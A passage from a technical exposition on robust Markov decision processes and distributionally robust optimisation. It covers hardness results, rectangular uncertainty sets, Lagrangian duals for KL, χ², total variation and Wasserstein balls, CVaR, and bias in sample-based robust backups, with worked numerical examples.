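Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that robust Markov decision processes are hard to solve in general. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) cites their work for the result that evaluating and improving a policy are both intractable for generic uncertainty sets. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the general problem as strongly NP-hard even for convex sets, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that even approximating the robust cost of a policy is NP-hard. A fast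 general algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give fast algorithms for a large class of other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors, that shows where the difficulty comes from. The proof uses a map of n towns joined by one-way roads. The agent makes no decisions. It starts in its home town and earns 1 whenever it is there. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, so that the outgoing probabilities of every town add up to 1 and so do the incoming ones. The condition on incoming probabilities couples the towns and forces the agent to return home within n steps on average, so the discounted return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). For five towns and γ = 0.9, this bound is 2.44.

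The adversary can reach the bound only if every trip home takes exactly n steps, which requires a round tour that visits each town once. Computing the worst-case return would therefore determine whether such a tour exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem. Without the condition on incoming probabilities, the set would be rectangular, and the adversary could send the agent round any loop that avoids home, which is easy to find.

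Some uncertainty sets allow links between states but remain tractable. In an r-rectangular set, every row of the kernel is a mixture of a few common factors with known, non-negative weights, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. A factor that is bad for one row is then bad for every row that uses it. Li and Shapiro show that, if costs do not depend on the next state, a single kernel is worst at all states and actions at once, and a deterministic policy is optimal. The robot's floor does not fit this form, because the ramp and the crate have different worst values of p. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* notes that neither s-rectangularity nor r-rectangularity contains the other, and that both allow an algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time.

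Others keep the general set and accept a harder computation. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the natural example of a single budget for the whole kernel, which the adversary must divide among all state-action pairs. It suggests that extending its regret analysis to such sets may require an extra term that depends on the distance to the closest rectangular set. According to the literature review in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), gradient-based methods can find the exact worst case of a policy for non-rectangular sets, but they require considerable computation. This is to be expected given the hardness result.

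### Choosing the kernel in advance or on arrival

Li and Shapiro distinguish two formulations for problems with a finite number of stages, which differ in when the adversary, nature, chooses the kernels. In the static formulation, nature fixes a kernel for each stage before the process starts. In the game formulation, nature picks a kernel from the same set after the process reaches a state.

Suppose the robot now has one job a day, either the ramp or the crate with equal probability. If nature fixes p before the job is known, the robot succeeds half the time for every p. If nature picks p after seeing the job, the robot always fails. The robust Bellman equation describes the second case, the game, because it takes a separate minimum in each state. It also solves the static problem, where nature chooses first, if for every policy some kernel in the set is worst in all states at once. Li and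 Shapiro show that sa-, s- and r-rectangular sets all meet this condition. Earlier authors had derived the recursion separately for each type of set, but Li and Shapiro use the game to cover all three with one short argument.

In an infinite-horizon problem with a rectangular set and an agent that follows the same rule at every visit to a state, the adversary gains nothing by changing its kernel over time, because it faces an ordinary MDP, which has an optimal policy that does not change over time.

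### Exchanging max and min

So far the agent has committed to a policy first. If nature had to commit first and the agent could respond, the agent would do at least as well. For compact sa-rectangular sets, the two orders always give equal values, because the worst distribution for each action is the same whatever the agent does, so nature gains nothing from knowing the agent's policy.

For s-rectangular sets, equality requires convexity in general. Li and Shapiro show this by restricting p to [0, ¼] or [¾, 1] in the left-or-right example. An agent that commits first still tosses a fair coin and fails with probability ½. If nature commits first, the agent picks the action with the lower failure probability, which is at most ¼. When p may take any value from 0 to 1, nature can choose p = ½, and the failure probability is ½ whoever commits first.

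If the sets U(s) are convex and compact, Sion's minimax theorem guarantees that the max-min and min-max values are equal in each backup. The theorem applies to functions that are concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's, and the expression in the s-rectangular Bellman equation is linear in each. The return of a whole policy does not have this property, so the proof has to apply the theorem to the backups one state at a time.

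When the exchange is valid, there are a policy π\* and a kernel P\* that are best replies to each other. The robust policy π\* is then also optimal in the ordinary MDP with kernel P\*. Solving that MDP with standard software may not recover a robust policy, though, because other policies can be optimal in it too. In the left-or-right example, P\* has p = ½ and every policy has cost ½, so the software might return "always left", even though only the fair coin keeps the cost at ½ when p is different.

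### What each side knows

Wang and colleagues examine when the robust Bellman equation gives the true robust value. The agent can base its actions on the whole history, the current state and time, or the state alone, and the adversary has the same three options. Combining these nine pairings with different ambiguity sets and randomised or deterministic agents gives 36 cases, of which 31 admit dynamic programming.

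| Ambiguity set | Agent's actions | Valid pairings | Where the equation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | randomised or deterministic | 9 of 9 | nowhere |
| s-rectangular, convex | randomised | 9 of 9 | nowhere |
| s-rectangular, not convex | randomised | 7 of 9 | the adversary uses the state alone and the agent uses history or time |
| s-rectangular, convex or not | deterministic | 6 of 9 | the agent uses more information than the adversary |

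The equation never overstates the robust value. When it fails, the agent can do better than the equation's solution, usually by learning which kernel it faces, as the agent with memory did in the previous section.

Wang and colleagues also construct a case in which a clock is enough. The process starts in state I, and the other two states are permanent. One of them is good and worth 3, and the other is worth nothing. The adversary fixes one of two kernels for the whole run:

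| Action in I | Kernel 1 | Kernel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | stay in I | good or worthless state, ½ each |
| a₂ | stay in I or good state, ½ each | stay in I or worthless state, ½ each |

With γ = 0.8, the robust Bellman equation gives state I a value of 1, which the agent achieves by playing a₁ three quarters of the time. But the agent gets a return of at least 1.2 against either kernel if it plays a₁ at the first step, a₂ at the second, and the three-quarters mixture after that. This works because a₁ always takes the process out of I under kernel 2. If the process is still in I at the second step, the kernel must be kernel 1, and a₂ is the right action. To follow this policy, the agent needs to know only the current state and the time.

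Deterministic agents can gain in a different way. In another of these examples, the process passes at random through one of two harmless states before the agent has to guess which of two actions the adversary has made bad. An agent that remembers which state it passed through can base its guess on that state, and the adversary cannot predict the guess because it knows only the current state and the time. The agent's expected return is then 0, while the Bellman equation for deterministic actions gives −γ³/(1 − γ²), or −3.84 at γ = 0.9.

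These distinctions reflect different beliefs about deployment. An adversary that fixes one kernel represents a real system that is an MDP with unknown transition probabilities. If the real system has hidden variables that the simulator omits, its behaviour will seem to depend on the past, so Wang and colleagues recommend a history-dependent adversary.

If the kernel is fixed and the s-rectangular set is not convex, a policy from the Bellman equation can be needlessly cautious. Wang and colleagues propose that the agent first explore every state and action for a set period, estimate the kernel, and then act on the estimate. As γ approaches 1, this policy's shortfall from the best achievable worst-case return, multiplied by 1 − γ, goes to zero. The proof requires that the agent can get from any state to any other under every kernel in the set, so it does not cover a machine that can break beyond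 repair.

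## How duality replaces the search for the worst distribution

Each robust backup minimises over next-state distributions, and DRO maximises over distributions of labelled examples. With 1,000 states the adversary has 1,000 probabilities to choose, and with continuous data it has infinitely many. Lagrangian duality reduces either search to optimising one or two numbers, the dual variables.

A small example illustrates both problems. Suppose an action leads to three next states with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these states are worth 10, 6 and 0. The expected value is 6.8. Subtracting each value from 10 gives losses of 0, 4 and 10, which we can treat as a predictor's losses on three kinds of labelled example that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training data. The expected loss is 3.2. Any distribution with expected value v has expected loss 10 − v, so the same distribution is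 worst in both problems.

### Deriving the dual for divergence balls

Total variation, KL and χ² all belong to the family of φ-divergences. Let w(i) = P(i)/P₀(i) be the factor by which the adversary scales the probability of outcome i. A φ-divergence averages a convex function of this factor,

D(P, P₀) = Σ P₀(i) φ(w(i)),

with φ(1) = 0, so that leaving a probability alone costs nothing. The function w ln w − w + 1 gives KL, (w − 1)² gives χ², and ½|w − 1| gives total variation.

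For a loss ℓ(i), the adversary chooses factors w(i) ≥ 0 to maximise Σ P₀(i) w(i) ℓ(i) under two constraints. The new probabilities must sum to one, and the divergence must not exceed ρ. Attach a multiplier η to the first constraint and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the second:

L = Σ P₀(i) w(i) ℓ(i) + η (1 − Σ P₀(i) w(i)) + λ (ρ − Σ P₀(i) φ(w(i))).

For any distribution in the ball, the term with η is zero and the term with λ is at least zero, so L is at least the expected loss. If we now drop the constraints and maximise L over all w ≥ 0, the result is an upper bound on the worst case, whatever λ and η are. Collecting terms gives

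L = η + λρ + Σ P₀(i) [ w(i)(ℓ(i) − η) − λφ(w(i)) ].

Each bracket contains only one factor, so we can maximise the brackets separately. Define the conjugate of φ as

φ\*(t) = max over w ≥ 0 of tw − φ(w).

The largest value of bracket i is then λφ\*((ℓ(i) − η)/λ), and the best of all the upper bounds is

min over λ ≥ 0 and η of η + λρ + λ E_P₀ φ\*((ℓ − η)/λ).

This is the dual problem. It no longer contains the adversary's distribution P, and its only expectation is under the nominal distribution. Because the dual is a minimisation, like the learner's problem, the two combine, and DRO becomes a single minimisation over the predictor, λ and η instead of a min-max problem. This minimisation is convex if the loss is convex in the predictor's parameters. In a robust MDP, the agent maximises and the adversary minimises, so the dual is a maximisation and combines with the agent's maximum over actions.

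### When the dual is exact

So far the dual is only an upper bound. Kuhn and colleagues prove that it equals the worst-case expected loss, a property called strong duality, if the nominal expected loss is not −∞, φ is continuous at 1, and ρ is positive. Their theorem covers both finite and continuous distributions. When the ball includes distributions that give probability to outcomes the nominal distribution never produces, as a total variation ball can, the dual needs another constraint involving the largest loss over all possible outcomes.

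The requirement of a positive radius is a case of Slater's condition, which requires some admissible point to satisfy every nonlinear inequality strictly. The nominal distribution does this whenever ρ > 0, because its divergence from itself is zero. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021), in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the condition depends on how one writes the constraint. The set {0} satisfies it when written as x = 0 but not when written as x² ≤ 0. A divergence ball of radius zero is like the second version. For KL and χ², the dual then reaches the right answer only in the limit as λ goes to infinity.

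### Closed forms

For KL, tw − φ(w) is largest at w = eᵗ, so φ\*(t) = eᵗ − 1. Setting the derivative of the dual with respect to η to zero gives η = λ ln E_P₀ e^(ℓ/λ), and only one variable remains:

worst-case loss = min over λ of λρ + λ ln E_P₀ e^(ℓ/λ)

worst-case value = max over λ of −λ ln E_P₀ e^(−V/λ) − λρ

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses the second formula in every step of robust value iteration. This replaces each minimisation over next-state distributions with the maximisation of a concave function of one variable.

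In the example with ρ = 0.05, λ = 10 gives 5.50 and λ = 20 gives 5.42. By weak duality, both are lower bounds on the worst-case value, so a solver that stops too early gives a cautious underestimate. The best choice, λ = 12.9, gives 5.55. The worst distribution scales each probability in proportion to e^(−V(i)/λ), and here the factors are 0.74, 1.02 and 1.62.

For χ², the best factor is 1 + t/2, or zero if that is negative. As long as no factor reaches zero, the dual is

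E ℓ + λρ + E (ℓ − η)²/(4λ),

with all expectations under P₀. The minimising η is the mean loss, which turns the last term into Var(ℓ)/(4λ), and the minimising λ is ½√(Var(ℓ)/ρ). The worst case is therefore

E ℓ + √(ρ Var(ℓ)), or for values E V − √(ρ Var(V)).

The values 10, 6 and 0 have variance 14.56, so a radius of 0.1 subtracts √1.456 = 1.21 from the mean and leaves 5.59. When some factors do reach zero, a slightly longer formula with a threshold η takes over:

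min over η of η + √( (1 + ρ) E max(ℓ − η, 0)² ).

For total variation, φ\*(t) is infinite above t = ½, which forces η to be at least max ℓ − λ/2. The dual increases with η, so η takes exactly this value. Writing τ for max ℓ − λ gives

min over τ of ρ max ℓ + (1 − ρ)τ + E max(ℓ − τ, 0).

The adversary moves a fraction ρ of the probability from the outcomes with the lowest losses to the outcome with the highest loss. In the example, it moves a probability of 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0, which lowers the expected value by 1.

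| Ball | Worst distribution | Expected value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution only | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| χ², radius 0.1 | (0.367, 0.320, 0.313) | 5.59 | 4.41 |
| KL, radius 0.05 | (0.372, 0.305, 0.323) | 5.55 | 4.45 |

When the radius is large enough, the KL ball includes distributions that put all their probability on one outcome. Such a distribution on outcome i has KL divergence ln(1/P₀(i)) from the nominal one, so in the example any radius above ln 5 = 1.61 lets the adversary choose the worthless state with certainty. Wang and colleagues show that in a whole MDP, the adversary can pick the worst reachable next state at every step if the radius is at least ln(1/p), where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel. The problem is then to find the policy whose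 worst path is best, and the sizes of the nominal probabilities no longer matter.

### Conditional value at risk

The total variation formula contains a quantity that finance and operations research use in its own right. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a loss at level β is

CVaR_β(ℓ) = min over τ of τ + (1/β) E max(ℓ − τ, 0).

This is the average loss over the worst fraction β of outcomes, and the best τ is the loss at which that fraction begins. With this definition, the worst case over a total variation ball is

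ρ max ℓ + (1 − ρ) CVaR_(1−ρ)(ℓ).

In the example with ρ = 0.1, the worst nine tenths of the outcomes have an average loss of 3.2/0.9 = 3.56, and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3.56 = 4.2, as before.

CVaR is itself a worst case over a set of distributions, all those the adversary can reach by multiplying each outcome's probability by at most 1/β. The corresponding φ is zero from 0 to 1/β and infinite beyond. Its conjugate is max(t, 0)/β, which turns the dual into the definition of CVaR. At β = 0.5, the adversary can double the probabilities of the two worse outcomes and give the best outcome probability zero. The resulting distribution is (0, 0.6, 0.4), with an expected loss of 6.4.

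This reading makes CVaR useful in supervised learning, where it can bound a group's average loss even if nobody recorded who belongs to the group. If a group makes up at least a fraction β of the training distribution, restricting the data to that group multiplies each probability by at most 1/β, so the group's average loss is at most CVaR_β. The bound can be very loose, though. In the river camera example, where a tenth of the pictures were taken at night, classifiers A and B have CVaRs of 59% and 82% at β = 0.1, ten times their training errors, but their error rates at night are 50% and 10%. B's bound is loose because the worst tenth of its data includes all its errors, by day and by night, plus some pictures it gets right.

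CVaR ranks A, the classifier that fails at night, above B, and any φ-divergence ball has the same problem when the loss is 0 or 1. The dual depends on the classifier only through the distribution of its loss under P₀, and for a 0–1 loss the training error determines that distribution. A higher training error never gives a lower worst case, so minimising the worst case cannot reverse ERM's ranking of two classifiers, whatever the radius. Ranking B above A requires either an uncertainty set that only reweights day against night or a loss that measures more than whether a prediction is correct.

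### Wasserstein balls

In a Wasserstein ball the adversary chooses where to move probability. Let c(z, z′) be the cost of moving one unit from z to z′, with a total budget of ρ, and attach a multiplier λ to the budget. A unit of probability that goes from z to z′ then contributes ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′). For a given λ nothing links the starting points, so the adversary sends the probability at each z wherever this difference is largest. The dual is

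min over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + E_P₀ max over z′ of [ ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′) ],

where z follows the nominal distribution. Kuhn and colleagues prove strong duality for ρ > 0 if the nominal expected loss is not −∞ and the loss is upper semicontinuous, which means that at a jump it takes the higher value. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, had proved it for costs equal to any power p ≥ 1 of a distance and for any nominal distribution, where earlier work had required p = 1 and an empirical distribution.

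Suppose the three next states, with values 10, 6 and 0, lie in that order on a line, one unit apart. Moving probability from the first state to the second lowers the expected value by 4 per unit of distance, from the first to the third by 5, and from the second to the third by 6. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary therefore moves 0.1 from the second state to the third. The worst distribution is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), with a value of 6.2. The best multiplier is 6, the largest loss per unit of distance, which gives the same value, 6.8 − 6 × 0.1 = 6.2. With a total variation ball of the same radius, the adversary took the probability from the first state instead.

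Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst distribution exists for a sample of N points, there is one in which each point moves as a whole to a single destination, except that one point may split between two. With ten observations in the proportions of the example, a budget of 0.1 moves one observation from the middle state to the worthless one. A budget of 0.05 moves half of that observation's weight.

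They also give an example where a divergence ball makes little sense. A poor camera records a photograph with too little contrast, and the learner sees only the histogram of grey levels. The KL divergence from this histogram is 5.05 for the true photograph and 2.33 for a version too dark to show much detail, so any KL ball that contains the true histogram also contains the dark one. The corresponding Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0. A Wasserstein ball of radius 40 contains the true histogram but not the dark one, because losing contrast moves each pixel only a short way along the grey scale.

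If every point can move by at most r, with no shared budget, the set is an ∞-Wasserstein ball. Its worst case has a simple form:

E_P₀ max over z′ within distance r of z of ℓ(z′).

Adversarial training of neural networks minimises this quantity on the training data by replacing each example with the most damaging perturbation within distance r and training on the result. Kuhn and colleagues credit the equivalence to Gao and co-authors. If the examples share a budget, the adversary can instead leave most of them alone and move a few a long way. The Lévy-Prokhorov ball allows both kinds of change, since every point may move by up to r and a fraction r of the probability may go anywhere. Its worst case is given by the total variation formula with the adversarially perturbed loss inside the CVaR.

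The Wasserstein dual has only one variable, but each evaluation requires an inner search for every training example. Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) state in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure* that the problem becomes one-dimensional provided that one can compute the expectation of the inner maximum. If the loss is concave in the data and the transport cost is convex, any local maximum of the inner problem is global. Gao and Kleywegt show that the DRO problem is then an ordinary robust optimisation problem, and a convex-concave one if the loss is also convex in the decision.

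Few losses in machine learning are concave in the data. The logistic loss is convex in the inputs, and the loss of a neural network is usually neither convex nor concave. A gradient search can therefore stop at a local maximum below the global one, which makes the computed worst case too small. This error is more serious than a poor choice of λ, which only makes the estimate too pessimistic. A large λ avoids the problem when the cost is a squared distance and the second derivative of the loss is at most L in every direction, because ℓ(z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖² is concave once λ exceeds L/2. But a large λ corresponds to a small radius, so this helps only against small shifts.

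The derivation also fails when the set of distributions is not convex. Kharitenko and colleagues study problems with several independent draws from the same unknown distribution. One of their examples has two draws, x₁ and x₂, and the loss ½(x₁ − x₂)². The nominal distribution puts all its probability on 0, and the cost is the squared distance, with a budget of ρ for each draw. If the draws must be independent and come from one distribution, the expected loss is the variance of that distribution, which is at most ρ. An ordinary Wasserstein ball for the pair, with a budget of 2ρ, also contains joint distributions in which x₂ is always −x₁, so its worst-case expected loss is 2ρ. A rectangular set is too pessimistic for the same reason when it allows a new kernel at each visit but the real kernel stays fixed.

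### What small radii do

Near w = 1, every smooth φ is close to the parabola ½φ″(1)(w − 1)². A small φ-divergence ball is therefore nearly a χ² ball of radius 2ρ/φ″(1), and

worst-case loss ≈ E ℓ + √( 2ρ Var(ℓ)/φ″(1) ).

So a small ball adds a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. The penalty is √(2ρ) standard deviations for KL, where φ″(1) = 1, and √ρ standard deviations for χ², where φ″(1) = 2. A KL radius of 0.05 and a χ² radius of 0.1 therefore give the same penalty to first order, which is why the results in the table are so close. Kuhn and colleagues show that the KL penalty is exact at every radius if the loss is linear and the nominal distribution is Gaussian. The worst distribution is then the same Gaussian with a shifted mean.

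Total variation behaves differently because ½|w − 1| has a kink at 1. In the example, the adversary moves probability from the best state to the worst, and each unit moved worsens the expectation by the full range of 10. The penalty is therefore 10ρ for any ρ up to 0.5. At small radii this is much less than a penalty proportional to √ρ, and it depends on the most extreme outcomes even if they are very rare.

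The standard-deviation formula becomes less accurate as the radius grows:

| KL radius | Mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations | Exact worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 6.418 | 6.413 |
| 0.05 | 5.59 | 5.55 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 2.71 |

The exact value is lower here because the distribution is skewed, with a fairly rare outcome far below the rest. For a loss with a heavy upper tail, the approximation can fail at every radius. For example, if the loss exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for t above 1, its variance is finite, but E e^(ℓ/λ) is infinite for every λ, so the KL worst case is infinite however small the ball is. Bounded losses avoid this problem.

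For χ², the penalty is exact up to the radius at which the best outcome loses all its probability, which is 1.42 in the example. Beyond that radius, the penalty is too large. At ρ = 2 the formula gives 1.40, while the true worst case is 1.52. At ρ = 4 it gives −0.83, although no state is worth less than 0. Improving an outcome can also lower the formula's value. At ρ = 2, raising the value of the best state from 10 to 12 lowers the penalised value from 1.40 to 1.17, because the variance rises faster than the mean, while the true worst case stays at 1.52. A learner who replaces the ball with a variance penalty at such a radius can therefore prefer a predictor that is worse on every example.

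Wasserstein balls penalise the steepness of the loss. Suppose the cost is a norm ‖z′ − z‖, the data can lie anywhere in the space, and the loss is convex and Lipschitz, which means that its slope never exceeds some constant; write lip(ℓ) for the smallest such constant. If λ is below lip(ℓ), a point can always gain by moving further in the steepest direction, and the inner maximum is infinite. If λ is at least lip(ℓ), no move pays. The best multiplier is therefore lip(ℓ) itself, and

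worst-case loss = E ℓ + ρ lip(ℓ).

Kuhn and colleagues show that usually no distribution attains this value. The adversary approaches it by moving a shrinking fraction of the probability increasingly far away.

For logistic regression with coefficient vector θ, if the adversary can change inputs but not labels, lip(ℓ) is a norm of θ, so DRO is exactly ERM with a norm penalty, a standard form of regularisation. The norm depends on how one measures changes in the inputs. With Euclidean distance, it is the Euclidean length of θ, and if the distance is the largest change in any single feature, it is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For θ = (3, 4) and a radius of 0.1, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.7 respectively.

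The squared error of a linear regression has no maximum slope, so any 1-Wasserstein ball on the inputs gives an infinite worst case unless θ = 0. A squared cost grows as fast as the loss and gives a finite answer. If the root mean squared distance that the inputs move is at most r, solving the dual gives

worst-case mean squared error = ( √MSE + r‖θ‖ )².

With a training error of 4, ‖θ‖ = 5 and r = 0.1, the worst case is 6.25.

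These equalities depend on the form of the model and on unbounded data. If brightness must lie between 0 and 1, the adversary cannot move points arbitrarily far, and E ℓ + ρ lip(ℓ) is only an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. The same is true for most losses that are not convex in the data.

For a smooth loss and a ball in which each point can move by at most r, a first-order expansion gives

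worst-case loss ≈ E ℓ + r E ‖∇ℓ‖,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the data. This is a gradient penalty. Its error is at most Lr²/2 if the second derivative of the loss never exceeds L in size, so it is accurate only where the slope hardly changes within distance r. For ℓ(z) = z² at z = 0 the gradient is zero and the penalty vanishes, although the adversary can raise the loss to r². A network that fits its training data very closely may be in a similar position, with small gradients at the training points and high losses a short distance away.

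### Robust backups as regularised backups

Putting a closed form into the robust Bellman equation turns each backup into an ordinary backup with a penalty. For a χ² ball of moderate radius,

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) − γ √(ρ Var V(s′)) ],

where both the mean and the variance are under the nominal kernel. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the three-outcome action has an ordinary backup of 7.12 and a robust one of 6.03. The penalty depends on V, so it changes from sweep to sweep, and it is large for actions that lead to next states of very unequal value.

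As with the machine, the choice of ball can determine which action is better. Suppose a second action has the same immediate reward as the three-outcome action but always leads to a state worth 6. Under KL or χ², the second action keeps its value of 6, which is higher than the three-outcome action's 5.55 or 5.59. Under total variation with radius 0.1, the adversary can move a tenth of the second action's probability to the worthless state. This lowers its value to 5.4, below the three-outcome action's 5.8.

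A modeller can also fix λ instead of ρ, so that the adversary is penalised by λ for each unit of KL divergence but has no hard limit on it. The worst-case loss is then λ ln E e^(ℓ/λ), which Kuhn and colleagues identify as the entropic risk measure, and the backup no longer needs a search for λ. They also cite a theorem that, apart from the plain expectation, this is the only relevant risk measure that gives the risk of the total when applied step by step. CVaR doesn't have this property. If two fair coins each give a loss of 1 on heads, each has a CVaR of 1 at β = 0.5, so applying CVaR at each step gives 2. The CVaR of the total loss is 1.5, because only half of the worst 50% of outcomes have two heads. A robust backup with a CVaR-type set is therefore more pessimistic than the CVaR of the whole return.

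Derman and Mannor's lower bound, mentioned earlier, approaches the link through regularisation. They estimate one transition model from each of n episodes, compute a policy's value in each model, average the values, and subtract a penalty. This certifies robustness with little computation, because it needs only standard value methods and a subtraction. But the penalty is large when γ is close to 1, and it is the same for all policies, so subtracting it cannot change which policy looks best. Their theorem also contains a sharper penalty that depends on the policy and the state, but subtracting it still gives only a lower bound on the robust value.

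For some other sets there is an equality, as Derman, Geist and Mannor showed in 2021. Suppose the rewards of all actions in a state are uncertain together, and the vector of errors has Euclidean length at most α. The worst error vector points directly against the vector of action probabilities, so the expected reward in that state is

Σ π(a | s) r(s, a) − α ‖π(· | s)‖.

The norm is 1 for a deterministic choice and 1/√A for a uniform choice among A actions, so randomising reduces the penalty. With two actions that pay 1 and 0.8 and α = 0.3, always taking the better one guarantees 0.70 in a single step, while taking it 77% of the time guarantees 0.713.

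If the transition probabilities from the state are also uncertain, within a Euclidean ball of radius β, the same calculation subtracts a further γβ‖π(· | s)‖‖V‖. The backup is then regularised twice, once through the policy and once through the value function. But this calculation allows any kernel error in the ball, including errors that make probabilities negative or stop them summing to one. Restricting the ball to valid kernels gives a smaller uncertainty set, so the robust value can be higher than the formula gives.

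### Entropy regularisation and changes in reward

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms add a bonus for randomness. They maximise expected reward plus τH(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) is the entropy of the action probabilities and τ > 0 sets its weight. The usual motive is exploration, but the bonus is also a worst case:

τH(π) = min of Σ π(a) δ(a) over all δ with Σ e^(−δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

Solving with a Lagrange multiplier confirms this, since the minimum is at δ(a) = −τ ln π(a) and substituting it gives the entropy. Maximising reward plus entropy is therefore the same as maximising reward after an adversary has added the worst δ from this set.

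Every δ(a) in the set is at least zero, so the adversary can only add reward. If every state has the same number A of actions, subtracting τ ln A from each δ(a) allows negative as well as positive changes and leaves the best policy the same. The condition is then that the average of e^(−δ(a)/τ) over the actions is at most 1, which implies that the average change in reward is never negative. With two actions and τ = 0.1, an adversary that lowers one reward by 0.05 has to raise the other by at least 0.105. It can never lower either reward by more than 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.069.

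Entropy regularisation therefore protects against changes that make some actions worse and others better, such as an error about which of two similar actions is preferable. The set contains no change that makes every action in a state worse. It also contains only changes in reward, so this argument gives no guarantee against a different transition kernel. The KL-robust backup does give that guarantee. It has a similar exponential form, but it takes a soft minimum over next states, whereas entropy regularisation takes a soft maximum over actions.

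## Why samples from training give a biased worst case, and the methods that correct it

The worst case is harder to estimate from training samples than an ordinary mean, even though its dual formulas contain only expectations under the nominal distribution. A mean is linear in the nominal distribution, so a single sampled next state gives Q-learning an unbiased target. The worst case is an expectation under a different distribution, from which the learner has no samples, and it depends nonlinearly on the nominal distribution. Reweighting the samples would help if the learner knew the worst-case weights, but those weights depend on the whole nominal distribution.

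### Why the plug-in estimate is too optimistic

The obvious method is to put the empirical distribution P̂ in place of P₀ and solve the same worst-case problem. The result is called the plug-in estimate. The dual shows which way it errs. For a loss and a φ-divergence ball, the worst case is

L(P₀) = min over λ ≥ 0 and η of η + λρ + λ E_P₀ φ\*((ℓ − η)/λ).

For fixed λ and η, the expression on the right is linear in P₀, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The empirical distribution equals P₀ on average, so Jensen's inequality gives

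E L(P̂) ≤ L(P₀).

The plug-in estimate therefore understates the worst-case loss on average. For values, the signs are reversed, so it overstates the worst case. Both errors are optimistic, and the same argument applies to the Wasserstein dual. The cause is similar to that of overfitting, except that here the dual variables fit the sample better than they fit the nominal distribution.

Take the action that leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose the learner has seen one next state. The empirical distribution puts all its probability on that state, and so does every distribution within a finite KL divergence of it. The estimate is therefore just the value of the sampled state, which averages 6.8, although the true worst case at radius 0.05 is 5.55. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 still lets the adversary move a tenth of the probability to the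 worthless state. The estimate is then 0.9 times the sampled value and averages 6.12, while the true worst case is 5.8. Larger batches reduce the error:

| Next states in the batch | Average χ² estimate, radius 0.1 | Average total variation estimate, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.80 | 6.12 |
| 2 | 6.18 | 5.92 |
| 10 | 5.68 | 5.80 |
| True worst case | 5.59 | 5.80 |

*Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) points out that in Q-learning with one sample per update, the plug-in version of a KL- or χ²-robust backup is the ordinary Bellman update, whatever the radius. The learner therefore learns the nominal policy instead of a robust one. In the example, an action that always leads to a state worth 6 is better than the three-outcome action under the KL ball, but a learner that uses one next state per update values the three-outcome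 action at 6.8 and prefers it. With two next states per update, the average KL estimate is 6.19, so the learner still prefers the three-outcome action.

More updates do not remove the bias. If the learner uses the χ² ball with batches of ten and averages the estimates from 10,000 batches, the random error shrinks to about 0.01, but the bias stays at 0.09. In an MDP the bias also accumulates. If every estimate of a next-state value is 0.09 too high and γ = 0.9, the values end up too high by 0.9 × 0.09/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.8.

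### Contamination sets, which avoid the bias

One ambiguity set has a worst case that is linear in the nominal distribution. In a contamination set, the next state follows the nominal distribution with probability 1 − R and any distribution q the adversary likes with probability R:

U = { (1 − R)P₀ + Rq : q any distribution }.

The adversary puts all of q on the state with the lowest value, so the worst-case expected value is

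(1 − R) E_P₀ V + R min V.

The learner can look up the lowest value in its table, so a single next state gives an unbiased estimate of the worst-case value, (1 − R)V(s′) + R min V. With R = 0.1, the three-outcome action has a value of 6.12. This is also the average of the one-sample total variation estimate above, so a learner that uses single samples to estimate the worst case over a total variation ball instead learns the value for the smaller contamination set inside it.

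Robust Q-learning with a contamination set needs almost no change to ordinary Q-learning, and Liang and colleagues report that earlier online methods relied on such sets. For the generative-model setting, Wang and colleagues, in their work on KL sets, quote a bound of order SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) samples. Liang and colleagues object that contamination sets ignore the nominal probabilities and can make a policy too cautious, since the adversary may send the agent to the worst state even from states that never lead there.

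A less obvious weakness appears when the worst case goes into the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γR min V + γ(1 − R) E V(s′) ].

The middle term is the same for every state and action, so it cannot change which action is best. The robust policy is therefore the optimal policy of the nominal MDP with discount factor γ(1 − R) instead of γ. For the machine that breaks down 10% of the time when it runs fast, a shorter horizon makes slow running less attractive, because its only advantage is fewer breakdowns later. At γ = 0.9 the operator therefore runs the machine fast for every R. With an ambiguity set in which only fast running could get worse, the operator ran it slowly. So learning with contamination sets is easy partly because the robust problem adds little to the nominal one.

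### When the learner has stored its data

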